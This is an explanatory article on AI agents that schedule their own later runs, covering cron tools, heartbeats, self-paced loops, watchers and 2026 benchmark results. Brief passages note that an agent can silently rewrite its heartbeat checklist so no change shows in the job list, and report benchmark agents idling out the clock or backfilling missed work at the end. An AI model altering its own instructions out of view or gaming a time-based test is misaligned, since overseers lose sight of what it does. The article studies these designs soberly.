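# AI agents that schedule their own future runs

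## What it means for an AI agent to schedule its own runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Until recently, a person had to start nearly every piece of an agent's work, and the agent reported back and stopped until someone sent another message. Many agents can now schedule work themselves by setting a reminder, a timer or a recurring job. At the scheduled time, the software starts the agent again without a person prompting it.

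Most of the technology AI agents use to schedule their own runs is old. The Unix program cron has started jobs at set times for decades, but language models now write some of the schedule entries.

### Model calls, harnesses and runs

A language model takes in text and produces text, and one request to it is a model call. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the input, sends it, reads the output and decides whether to call the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Other agents follow much the same pattern.

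The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that requests an action, such as running a command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message without requesting a tool. At that point, as Bolin puts it, "control returns to the user."

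That whole stretch of work, from the event that starts it until the agent stops, is a run. A session is a series of model calls that share one growing conversation history, and it usually contains several runs. (Codex has its own names for these: a run is a "turn" and a session is a "thread".)

Nothing carries over inside the model from one call to the next. Calls don't change its parameters, which were fixed in training, and the model does no work for the user between calls. An agent appears to remember a conversation because the harness sends the conversation again. Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models have to send the full history with every request, according to the company's *Using the Messages API*. They can even insert replies that Claude never wrote, since the model has no record of its own to compare them with.

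Codex works in the same way, and Bolin acknowledges that the total text sent during a session grows with the square of the session's length. If every call adds about the same amount, the hundredth sends a hundred times as much as the first. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, but each call can hold only a limited amount of text, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. A run that begins late in a long session may therefore work from a condensed version of what the user first asked for.

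Anthropic has a partial exception in beta, called message threads, in which it stores the conversation and later requests include only the new messages. The stored conversation is only text, and the thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an agent that checked something every ten minutes would find the thread expired each time.

A model cannot wait. If it writes "I'll look again in ten minutes" and calls no tool, no later run will happen. It can call a command that sleeps for ten minutes, but that only holds the present run open. For a later run to happen, something outside the model has to track the time and then have the harness call the model again, with enough text for the model to continue the job.

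### A change, its tests and the next morning

For example, a programmer might submit a change to a shared codebase where an automatic service tests every change before anyone merges it. The tests are slow, so she tells her coding agent to "watch this change until the tests pass" and turns to something else.

Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a tool in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, named `CronCreate`, which takes a schedule, a prompt, and a choice between firing once and repeating. The model might call it with `*/10 * * * *`, cron's notation for every ten minutes, and a prompt it wrote itself, such as "check whether the tests on this change have passed; if so, tell the user and cancel this job". The harness stores the entry under a short identifier, and the run ends. A plain scheduler then checks every second for entries that are due. When this entry is due and the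 agent is idle, the scheduler feeds the stored prompt into the session, which starts a new run. The model reads the history and the prompt, checks the tests, reports that they have not finished, and stops.

The stored entry is a trigger, a rule that starts a run at a set time or when something happens. It is a self-created trigger because the agent set it with a tool, even if the programmer asked for it.

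Several checks later, early in the evening, the agent finds the test service stuck behind a long queue. The model calls the scheduling tool again, this time for a single run the next morning. The programmer had asked the agent to keep watch, but she had not explicitly asked for a morning run, and the model scheduled it during a run she did not start. The ten-minute job also continues unless the agent cancels it.

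Agents schedule their own runs for ordinary tasks. Anthropic's sample requests include "in 45 minutes, check whether the integration tests passed", and another that has the agent check the tests repeatedly and "address any review comments". The second request involves more than monitoring, since addressing a comment generally means changing code.

The model starts each call with only the text it is given, so the prompt inside the trigger matters a lot. *Automations*, OpenAI's manual page for scheduled work in Codex, advises making that prompt "durable" by writing down what the agent should do each time it runs, how to tell whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask the user. This advice is for jobs that return to the same conversation. The prompt matters even more for jobs that start each run in a fresh session, which Codex also allows.

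### Who set the trigger

A run is self-scheduled only if a trigger that the agent set earlier starts it. Other runs begin because a person asks for them or because of an outside event, such as a customer's message or a colleague's comment on a change.

Product menus tend to classify runs by whether a time or an event starts them. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a choice between a schedule, for work at a chosen time, and an app event, such as a new Gmail message or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). Anthropic likewise offers cloud tasks that start at a scheduled time or on an event. One example searches every week for out-of-date documentation. Another starts when someone merges a change to a software library, and copies the change into a sister library in a different language. This distinction is sensible for a menu, but whether a run is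 self-scheduled depends on whether the agent wrote the rule that starts it. A person can write a schedule, and an agent with the right tool can subscribe itself to events.

When a ChatGPT user fills in the form for a new task and picks an hour, the run begins without her, but she chose both its content and its time, so it seems fair to treat it as her own delayed request. She could instead write "Let me know when my package is delivered" in a conversation. OpenAI illustrates the result with a task titled Package Delivery Watch, which checks the user's Gmail every hour. Her message mentions neither Gmail nor an hourly check. The model had to work out both, so the trigger is self-created.

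How much the agent decides varies widely. "Remind me at 3pm to push the release branch" leaves it almost nothing to decide. It decides far more when a user types Claude Code's `/loop` command, which repeats a prompt, with nothing after it. Claude then chooses the delay before each repetition, from a minute to an hour, and works through a standing list: unfinished work from the conversation, then the current pull request, then cleanup such as bug hunts. Anthropic rules out new initiatives beyond that list and permits irreversible actions only where they continue something the conversation already authorized.

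Some triggers come from neither the user nor the model. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may add a weekly finance update to the user's task list, and OpenAI's help page has an entry for people who wonder why they received an update they never created. A product rule appears to add the task. No agent decided to schedule it, but it is easy to mistake for an agent's initiative because the user didn't ask for it.

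As with the package watch, the programmer gave the goal of the ten-minute check and the agent picked the interval. Her morning follow-up is one step further from what she typed, because the agent made two scheduling decisions in between.

### From self-prompting loops to scheduling tools

Auto-GPT, the first widely noticed attempt to let a program work without a person prompting each step, did not schedule its own runs. A developer working under the name Significant Gravitas released the open-source program, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Significant Gravitas launches Auto-GPT* (2023) gives the release date as 30 March and emphasizes the program's ability to prompt itself. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the developer's own description, includes a demonstration dated 16 April 2023 and states that the program "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" (LLM stands for large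 language model) to pursue whatever goal the user sets. Chaining lets a single run continue without a person between model calls, but it does not by itself let a program stop on Monday and resume on Thursday.

Scheduling reached a mass-market product on 14 January 2025, when OpenAI began a beta of scheduled tasks for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Teams subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described the user telling ChatGPT "what you need and when", so in that account the user set the timing.

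In 2026 coding agents got their own scheduling tools. The entry for 7 March in Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists the `/loop` command together with "cron scheduling tools for recurring prompts within a session". Three days later Anthropic added a setting that stops scheduled jobs in mid-session. A month after that, with the release covered in Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026), users could leave out the interval and Claude would schedule the next round according to the task. Claude could also avoid repeated checks altogether by starting a background program that sends a message into the conversation when there is something to react to.

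OpenAI was taking Codex in the same direction. Its tutorial *Automations* (2026), dated 23 April, advertised an agent that returns at the scheduled time "instead of waiting for you to come back". According to OpenAI's manual for the feature, Codex can create and revise scheduled jobs from within a conversation, and so can skills, which are packaged sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. OpenAI gives the example of a skill for looking after a pull request, which could set up a recurring job that checks the request's status and addresses new feedback from reviewers. A user who invoked such a skill might never mention a schedule.

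OpenAI then introduced dots on 29 September 2026. These are personal "always-on agents" inside ChatGPT that keep working on a user's goals between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. According to notes from the same day, changes in connected apps can start automations. On 28 October OpenAI began a beta in which a dot can text its user first. "Always-on" fairly describes the service, but the underlying model still runs one call at a time, and it is debatable whether the combination counts as a persistent agent.

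### What a builder has to settle

The programmer's small request raises most of the questions involved in building a scheduling facility or judging whether one is safe. Something must wake the agent at the right time. The morning follow-up should still happen if her laptop restarts overnight. A check every ten minutes comes to 144 runs a day, so there has to be a limit on runs and spending, and a rule that ends the checks if the tests never pass.

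Another question is what the later runs may do. The morning run will have some set of permissions, possibly ones she granted the day before with only the afternoon's work in mind. Its instructions may also be influenced by text the agent read along the way, which a stranger could have planted. Somebody has to decide which of these schedules should wait for her approval.

Two questions remain about how to describe the result. The first is whether she started the morning run, which will matter if it breaks something. The second is whether one agent has been working since yesterday afternoon or a series of separate runs that happen to share notes.

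## Choosing how the agent gets its next turn

The programmer's ten-minute job is one way to bring an agent back. The agent could also choose a new delay after every check, or leave a small program to watch the tests and wake the model when they finish. These arrangements differ mainly in what determines when the next run happens. Control engineers studied that question long before language models existed, because they had to decide how often a controller should measure a machine and correct it.

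A periodic controller measures at fixed intervals, whatever the machine is doing. An event-triggered controller acts when a condition on the machine's state holds, for example when a temperature has drifted two degrees from its target. A self-triggered controller works out, at each measurement, when to take the next one. Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada covered the theory in a 2012 tutorial, *An Introduction to Event-Triggered and Self-Triggered Control*. The self-triggered rule is

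t(k+1) = t(k) + G(x(k))

where t(k) is the time of the kth measurement, x(k) is the state the controller found then, and G is a function that turns that state into a waiting time. If G always gives the same answer, the rule is periodic. In lecture slides at KTH, the Stockholm university, Johansson makes the case for event-based control with a line he credits to the control theorist Karl Åström: "If it ain't broken, don't fix it."

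According to *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018), an event-triggered controller has to monitor the system constantly and may need the communication channel at any moment. Engineers can schedule periodic and self-triggered control, but a self-triggered controller has to estimate in advance how long it can safely wait, and cautious estimates make it act more often than an event-triggered one would.

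For an agent, a run corresponds to a measurement. Cron jobs and heartbeats are periodic, watchers are event-triggered, and a loop in which the agent picks its own delay is self-triggered, with the model in the place of G. An engineer chooses G so that the system provably stays stable between measurements, but a language model's guess that a build needs another 20 minutes comes with no such guarantee.

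### Asking for one more call

The earliest of these mechanisms gave the model another turn immediately. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) let a model manage its own memory by moving text between its limited prompt and outside storage. This often took several function calls in a row, such as searching old messages, turning to the next page of results and then answering. If the model added the flag `request_heartbeat=true` to any function call, the harness ran the function, added the output to the prompt and called the model again. Without the flag, the model did not run again until an outside event occurred, such as a user's message, an alert that the user had logged in, or a timer on a regular schedule.

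The flag stored nothing and set no timer. According to Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, which documents the same mechanism in the successor system, the flag defaulted to false. When the model set it to true, the server restarted the loop with a short system message acknowledging the request. If a tool call failed, the server supplied a heartbeat automatically so that the model could see the error and try again.

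Letta has since dropped heartbeats from its recommended design. Newer models are trained to chain tool calls and stop on their own, and the company reports better performance when the harness follows that pattern. Letta's *Architecture migration guide* still advises developers not to switch to the new design if critical parts of their system depend on heartbeats. To run a Letta agent repeatedly on a timer, developers now have to trigger the runs from outside and explain the setup in the prompt.

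In current products, "heartbeat" nearly always means a wake-up at regular intervals. Older code may use the word differently, so it helps to check which meaning applies. MemGPT's heartbeat flag, for example, extends a run that is already going and cannot start a new one an hour later.

### Cron tools

Docker's *Scheduler Tool* describes a timer that works much like the `CronCreate` call in the programmer's example but takes simpler times, such as `in:10m` or `every:15m`. When an entry comes due, the scheduler only inserts the stored instruction into the agent's loop. The agent then acts with its ordinary tools, so the timer doesn't let it run commands outside its permissions. A one-off entry ends when it fires, and a recurring one continues until the agent cancels it or the session stops.

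Docker counts intervals from the moment a job is created, so an hourly job set at 10:20 comes due at 11:20. Cron notation specifies clock times instead, but a job may not run at exactly the time specified. Anthropic shifts the times in Claude Code so that it doesn't receive every user's nine o'clock request at once. A job that repeats every ten minutes runs late by a constant amount of up to five minutes, and a one-off job set for the hour or half hour can run up to 90 seconds early. For a reminder that must not come early, Anthropic recommends picking another minute, such as 9:03.

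Cron's notation can also be surprising. The entry `0 9 15 * 1` means nine o'clock on every 15th and every Monday, though it looks as if it means only a 15th that falls on a Monday. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, this results in five or six runs a month where the writer wanted one at most. (OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their messaging apps, email and calendars.) Claude Code follows the same rule, so a model that turns plain-language requests into cron entries has to account for it.

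A cron job contains only a schedule and stored text, so it runs just as often when the tests are stuck as when they are about to finish.

### A heartbeat every half hour

A cron job usually carries a particular task, while a heartbeat wakes the agent to check a list for anything that needs doing. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software creates and maintains one heartbeat job for each agent that has heartbeats turned on. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour when the user connects with an Anthropic login.

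In OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, the checklist was a file called `HEARTBEAT.md` in the agent's workspace. At each heartbeat, the harness sent the model a fixed prompt as a user message, telling it to read the file and follow it strictly, not to revive old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention. If the model's reply began or ended with `HEARTBEAT_OK` and contained no more than 300 other characters, the harness discarded it. If the file existed but was effectively empty, the harness skipped the model call. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

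A heartbeat's main advantage over separate jobs is that one run can cover several checks. OpenClaw recommended a heartbeat for checking an inbox every half hour, because the same run could also check the calendar and notifications. It recommended cron for tasks that had to run at exact times and for one-off reminders.

OpenClaw has since narrowed the design. It now keeps the checklist in a database entry called the monitor scratch, the harness adds the checklist to the prompt, and the silent reply is `NO_REPLY`. Checklist items could previously have their own intervals, which put a second scheduler inside the first. OpenClaw now converts those items into ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own timing and run history.

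Heartbeat runs are not strictly self-scheduled, because the software sets their timing. But the agent can change what future runs do without changing their schedule. During a heartbeat, it can return new scratch text that completely replaces the checklist for later heartbeats. This text never appears in OpenClaw's list of jobs, so someone who checks that list for new instructions will see no change to the heartbeat.

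An OpenClaw heartbeat that finds nothing sends no message, so in the chat window it looks the same as one that never ran. A user who relies on the heartbeat needs to check now and then that it is running, using the command that shows the last heartbeat event. The heartbeat has no finishing condition, so it continues until someone turns it off.

### Letting the agent choose the delay

When a Claude Code user leaves the interval out of `/loop`, Claude sets each delay by calling the `ScheduleWakeup` tool. The delay can be at most an hour, and the harness prints it with Claude's reason for choosing it. The pending wake-up appears in the task list as a one-off entry. When it comes due, the model receives the loop's prompt again in the same conversation, does the work and chooses another delay. Anthropic says Claude waits briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending.

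To end the loop, Claude calls the same tool with `stop: true`. An iteration may also end without setting a new delay or stopping the loop, perhaps because the model was working on a failing test and finished with an ordinary message. Claude Code then schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later. If that iteration doesn't reschedule either, the loop ends.

A cron job keeps running if the agent forgets about it, but a self-paced loop stops, and the user may not realize that the checks have ended. The fallback, one extra wake-up, protects against a single lapse without keeping an abandoned loop running.

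OpenClaw avoids the problem by combining the two methods. One release added a feature that OpenClaw describes as letting jobs "choose their next check within operator bounds". A recurring job keeps its normal schedule, and the operator can set a shortest and longest wait. During a run, the agent may propose when to check next, for example in 30 minutes. The harness adjusts the proposed wait to fit the operator's limits and counts it from the end of the run. If the agent proposes nothing, or the run fails, the normal schedule applies, so the agent can change the job's timing but cannot end the job by forgetting to propose a next check.

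The harness can set the delay instead of the model. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes how this works in the company's Hermes agent. A loop without a specified interval starts with a one-minute wait. While the agent's replies stay the same, the harness keeps doubling the wait, up to 15 minutes. When a reply differs from the last one, the wait returns to one minute. The harness compares replies locally, without extra model calls, and ignores timestamps. The agent can end the loop by writing `LOOP_COMPLETE` on its own line.

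This rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it depends on how the agent words its replies. If the agent reports that 14 of 37 checks are complete and later that 20 are, the wait returns to one minute because the replies differ, even though there is no real news. The rule also cannot use what the agent knows, whereas a model that has read in the project's notes that the tests take 40 minutes could wait that long. Researchers have begun to measure how well models time their checks in practice.

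### Watchers

Any timer runs the model to check whether something has happened. A watcher is an ordinary program that does this check and runs the model only when there is something to act on.

Claude Code runs background programs through a tool called `Monitor`, which turns each line of a program's output into a new message in the conversation. Anthropic says this replaces the older method of having the agent run a command that sleeps. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, `Monitor` needs the user's permission in the product's manual mode, while `CronCreate` does not.

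OpenClaw attaches a small script to a scheduled job. In its main example, which is close to the programmer's request, the scheduler runs a script every 30 seconds to fetch a pull request's test status and compare it with the last saved status. The script returns whether to fire, a message, and the new status to save. If it returns `fire: false`, the scheduler saves the status and waits for the next check. If it returns `fire: true`, the scheduler starts a run whose prompt is the job's standing instruction followed by the script's message. A job can also switch itself off after its first successful firing.

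A script that checks a status every 30 seconds runs 2,880 times a day, but the model runs only when the status changes. The script is still a periodic check, but each check uses almost no compute, so the constant monitoring that makes event-triggered control awkward for engineers is hardly a burden here.

The hard part is then writing the condition. OpenClaw's example fires on any change in the set of test statuses, and its first check also counts as a change because there is no saved status to compare with. The model would wake at the start, when some tests began running, when the first ones passed, and so on. For someone who wants to know the result, it would be better to fire when a test fails or when all tests have finished.

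Conditions can also be too narrow. A watcher that fires only on success won't fire when the tests fail or when its own status request times out. OpenClaw advises writing the condition to cover anything that calls for action, since a watcher that goes quiet after an error "looks healthy while broken". With the programmer's stuck queue, the status would stay the same all evening, so a script looking for changes would never fire. It would need another condition, such as firing if nothing has changed for an hour.

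Scripts should only read and never act. If the run that a watcher starts fails, OpenClaw does not save the new status, so the watcher can fire again for the same change. That is the right behaviour for a notification, but a script that also posts a comment could post it again. Scripts also cannot judge some conditions, such as whether a reviewer's comment calls for a code change. A script can detect that a comment has arrived, but a model has to read it.

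### The same conversation or a fresh session

Whatever triggers the run, the builder has to decide what text the model receives. The run can continue the existing conversation or start a new session with only the stored prompt and the agent's standing instructions.

In OpenAI's Codex, a thread automation returns to the current conversation, while a standalone automation starts fresh every time and puts its findings in a separate inbox. To choose between them, the developer blog post *Two kinds of scheduled work in Codex* on jxnl.co suggests asking whether the job would need the earlier conversation if it ran tomorrow. A morning summary of email and calendar wouldn't, but a job that checks a pull request, answers comments and keeps the tests passing would, because the conversation holds what the agent has already tried and which comments it has dealt with.

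Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction in Hermes that runs inside the current conversation whenever it is idle, whereas Hermes cron jobs start a new session each time. Because heartbeats share the conversation, they never interrupt a run, messages from the user go first, and several missed heartbeats merge into one.

The main argument for a fresh session is cost. OpenClaw estimates that moving heartbeats out of the main conversation cuts the text sent per run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). At one heartbeat every half hour, that is 4.8 million tokens a day against 240,000 at most. Caching narrows the gap only if the next run starts before the cache expires. Anthropic starts five-minute jobs 15 seconds early because a run exactly five minutes after the last would miss a five-minute cache.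 With that cache, a user whose agent checks every ten minutes pays to process the whole conversation each time.

A fresh session loses anything that nobody wrote into the prompt. Suppose the programmer said at lunchtime that the agent must not touch the database files. In a fresh run that evening, the agent will know this only if it wrote the restriction into the trigger or into standing instructions. The agent also has nobody to ask during the run. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, isolated runs include an explicit rule that no one is present to clarify or approve, so the final reply has to be the finished result, not a plan or a question.

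An instruction can also be lost when the agent stays in the same conversation, because the harness eventually condenses a long history into a summary. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on. No error appears, later work builds on the faulty summary, and the agent cannot recover the constraint once the original text is gone. Regular wake-ups add text to the conversation, so the harness summarizes it sooner. A long history can also lead the agent to take up a task the user finished with days ago, which is presumably why OpenClaw's heartbeat prompt forbids repeating old tasks from prior chats.

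Sharing a conversation can also leave the user with the wrong model. An operator may run heartbeats on a cheaper, smaller model. In OpenClaw, a heartbeat in the main session can leave that model in place for the user's next message, and the conversation may then exceed its context window.

OpenClaw offers two compromises. A "current" job runs separately, reads a limited amount of recent text from the conversation that created it, and posts its result back there. A custom session keeps its own history from run to run, separate from the main conversation, which suits work like a daily status report that builds on earlier ones. With any of these options, an instruction that must hold is safest in the stored prompt, where neither a fresh start nor a summary can remove it.

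### Wake-ups that need no model

Some scheduled tasks need no judgement when they run. Zhu and colleagues, who built the open-source agent framework SemaClaw at the appliance maker Midea, divide scheduled tasks into four modes. Pure notification sends a message written in advance, and pure script runs a fixed program, for example to collect data or process files. Neither uses any tokens. Pure agent starts a full agent run with a stored prompt. The hybrid mode runs a script first and passes its output to an agent, which suits tasks where gathering the data takes more effort than interpreting it.

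In the hybrid mode SemaClaw describes, the agent runs every time but has less to read, so each run costs less. A watcher instead saves money by reducing the number of runs. A builder can use both, with a script that gathers the details and decides whether they are worth a model call.

Pure notification works for a reminder to stretch, but a message that depends on the user's plans can be out of date by the time it is sent. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who mentions an interview the next day. The assistant prepares a good-luck message for the morning, and the message goes out even though the user has since said the interview was cancelled. Yang's framework separates two kinds of stored action: sending a prepared message, and reconsidering at a set time with the wording left open. It also requires checking a prepared message against the latest context before sending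 it.

Running that check on every reminder would bring back the model call that pure notification was meant to avoid. A reasonable rule is to run it only when something could happen in the meantime that would make the message wrong. "The weekly meeting starts in ten minutes" needs a model only if meetings get moved and the script cannot read the calendar. For a message that depends on how the user's day went, the agent should store a point at which to reconsider.

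### Waiting for the programmer's tests

Suppose the test service gets stuck at six in the evening and the tests finish shortly before eight the next morning. Suppose also that the agent's replies never change in the meantime, the self-paced loop settles on its longest delay, and the watcher fires only when the tests are done. The mechanisms would then compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Model runs in 14 hours | Longest delay before the agent notices |
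|---|---|---|
| Cron job every 10 minutes | 84 | 10 minutes |
| Hermes loop, waits growing to 15 minutes | 59 | 15 minutes |
| OpenClaw heartbeat every 30 minutes | 28 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Code self-paced loop at 1 hour | 14 | 1 hour |
| Watcher checking every 30 seconds | 1 | 30 seconds |
| One-off job the next morning | 1 | up to 14 hours |

If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, the cron job would send 8.4 million tokens overnight to learn one fact. The self-paced loop does better, but its one-hour limit prevents the agent from scheduling its next turn for the morning, even after it has worked out that nothing will happen before then. The watcher is the best choice if the program can keep running overnight.

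A good arrangement for her would use more than one mechanism. A watcher fires when a test fails, when every test has passed, or when the status has not changed for an hour. If every test passes, a script can notify her without calling a model. A failure should start a new model turn in the existing conversation, because the model will probably need to know what the change was for to understand the failure.

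The agent's one-off morning run is then a backup in case the watcher has died or the queue never cleared. Before ending the evening's run, the agent should cancel the ten-minute job, which is no longer useful. The morning run's stored prompt should make sense to a model that has seen nothing else, for instance: "Check whether the tests on this pull request have finished. Report the result to the user. If they failed, summarize the failure but do not change any code. If they are still waiting, say so and schedule nothing further." It should also include the pull request's number and her lunchtime instruction about the database files.

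## Checking that the agent wakes at the right time

The overnight comparison above assumed that every mechanism works as planned, so the agent keeps choosing sensible delays and the watcher has the right condition. In 2026, several research groups tested assumptions like these. Most put agents in simulated environments where events happen regardless of what the agents do, and counted what the agents missed.

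### Sleep, watcher and cron over simulated weeks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts to agents on a simulated clock. Agents could see only what was public by the simulated time, and the clock moved only when the agent waited. The eight tasks covered two weeks to two months each. The researchers tested eight models, with three to six runs for each combination of model and mechanism. They chose cheaper models, such as GPT-5.6 luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, because some runs cost $20 even with these.

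One version of each agent had a sleep tool, another wrote its own watchers in Python, and a third woke on a cron schedule. The researchers call the cron version agent-managed, but they wrote its starting schedule, such as every six hours for the news task, and the agent cannot change it. The agent can only add its own triggers, and in one published trace it added none. The cron results therefore mostly show how agents perform when people have set a minimum number of wake-ups.

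The table gives averages across the eight models, based on the scores that Jin and colleagues published for each. A perfect score is 100. On the forecasting task, an agent that always gave the base rate would score zero.

| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a digest of popular posts every day | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Report three market prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Enter company filings in a web form before the market opens | 28 | 50 | 55 |
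| Respond to trades and margin calls on a broker's website | 54 | 47 | 63 |
| Warn of sudden moves in prediction markets | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Notice when the news settles an open question | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick Reddit posts that will become popular | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Keep up probability forecasts on 60 questions | −7 | −3 | −20 |

Cron's clearest lead over sleep is on the filing task, one of the two tasks done in a web browser. Cron scored higher for six of the eight models, and agents using sleep sometimes skipped whole days. On the broker task, the other browser task, the paper also reports a statistically significant lead for cron over sleep (p = 0.023). The scores for individual models don't show one, though, since cron scored higher for four models and lower for the other four. Its higher average comes mainly from Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, which each scored about 45 points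 higher with cron. Cron did beat the watcher on the broker task for all eight models.

On forecasting, cron did worse than sleep for seven of the eight models. Agents woke most often under cron, and each time they tended to push their forecasts further towards a certain yes or a certain no, so they ended up confidently wrong on many questions. An unnecessary wake-up can therefore do harm as well as cost money, because the agent may feel obliged to do something with it. (A coding agent that wakes every ten minutes to look at unchanged tests has the same opportunity to start fixing things.)

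Watchers suited the hourly price check, where a program can do nearly all the work. With them, GPT-5.6 terra scored 100 at an average cost of 23 cents a run. GPT-5.6 luna's programs cost about a cent, compared with almost $7 for its cron runs, but their scores averaged only 74. The standard deviation was 37 points, so some of the programs evidently worked and others didn't.

An agent that schedules its own runs can also plan around a known event. In one run of the prediction-market task, GPT-5.6 terra woke at midnight on the day of a US employment report and chose to sleep until 13:40. It then predicted a market fall, which came one minute later. In a run with the six-hourly schedule, GPT-5.6 luna woke at 12:05, predicted a rise, and did not wake again until after the market had fallen. Jin and colleagues saw this kind of planning in only four of the two models' repeated runs, none of them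 under cron.

### The same agent, run again

In every task, differences between repeated runs of the same model and mechanism explained more of the variation in scores than the model, the mechanism or the pairing of the two. Scores usually varied less between runs with cron. On the hourly price check, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 27.5 points with sleep, 17.5 with a watcher and 4.7 with cron. On the filing task, it was 19.3 with sleep, 30.0 with a watcher and 14.3 with cron.

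Some of this is luck on individual events, but some comes from habits that last for a whole run. In one run of the daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the sleep tool and worked normally for a week. It then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. It would have passed a test that lasted only a week.

Other agents chose a bad interval at the start and never reconsidered it. On the Reddit task, agents with the sleep tool often picked an interval early, and their median interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. One run of Qwen 3.7-plus that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while another that woke every six hours scored 38. Cron doesn't fully solve this. One agent that woke on schedule decided to wait for more comments and missed its deliveries. Another woke at every trigger and did nothing.

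Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy for poor early choices. They started three copies of the agent, accepted output only from the copy with the best results so far, and dropped the weaker copies on the second and seventh days. On the Reddit task, this raised the average score in all six combinations they tried, at about 1.6 times the cost. The method depends on learning quickly whether earlier decisions were right, which is possible with Reddit comments. It didn't consistently help on the prediction-market task.

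More capable models differ a lot in how well they keep time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, did so in 4%. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, and its median run lasted 0.3 times the requested period. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable 1.9 times. Most of the gap remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses on a smaller set of tasks.

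Even Astra, which was punctual, did not always work the whole time. In 14 of 158 transcripts that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then sleep until the time was up. The test measures the length of one run, not the gaps between runs, but an agent needs a similar ability to follow an instruction like "keep an eye on this until tomorrow". A model that stops whenever the job seems done may well stop watching too early.

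### Reminding the agent to check

An agent that wakes on time must also remember what it meant to do. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a text version of Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how people remember to do things later. The simulated week has 80 steps and 81 deferred tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, the agent continues its daily activities and picks whatever is now due from a menu that also contains decoys. Some cues appear only if the agent queries one of 11 sources, such as the clock or email.

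The score balances two kinds of error:

F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

Here H is the number of due actions the agent took, F is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and M is the number of due actions it missed. Taking every action at every step would reduce M but greatly increase F.

Eight models went through the same week in several configurations. The plain agent had no help, and another version kept a short written list of pending tasks. With the optional heartbeat, the agent could turn on a reminder that fired every 30 or 60 minutes. With the automatic heartbeat, the harness turned the reminder on at the start of each day. The reminder suggested sources to check but did not include their contents.

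| Configuration | Average F1 | Actions taken when not due, all eight models | Tasks needing the clock, done on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | 60.0% | 199 | 46.4% |
| Written list | 62.8% | 134 | 45.3% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 54.7% |
| Automatic, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 55.2% |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 60.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent. It is the average for the optional heartbeat, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration.)

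The automatic reminders got agents to look at the clock and complete more of the tasks that depended on it. But they also more than doubled the number of actions taken at the wrong time, which outweighed the gain. Even with a reminder every 30 minutes, agents still neglected sources other than the clock and completed only 15.8% of the tasks whose cues appeared in them.

The evidence for the optional heartbeat is weaker than the average scores suggest. It raised scores by an average of 5.1 points over no heartbeat, but most of that gain came from the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the average gain is 1.5 points. GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no help. Each figure comes from a single run of each model on one fixed week, and the ReLiveGym results suggest that a second run could easily change a score by several points. The finding that automatic reminders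 produce many mistimed actions rests on a much larger difference.

A better record of what is pending seems to help more than extra reminders. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a separate store that holds each intention with its goal, its condition if it has one, and whether it should happen once or repeatedly. At each step the model judges whether the condition holds, and can act, look for a missing fact or wait. The software removes a one-off intention as soon as the agent has acted on it. On PM-Bench, this system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 52%, with no memory system, to 76%. The miss rate fell from 57% to 25%, and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 10%.

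A trigger's stored prompt can carry such a condition too, as in "Share the slides once the approval email has arrived; otherwise do nothing".

### Sleeping or waiting for a change

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests shorter waits, in which an agent has to notice one event on a web page. It has 100 monitoring tasks set in imitations of ten popular applications, including email, a stock-trading app and a code-hosting site. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

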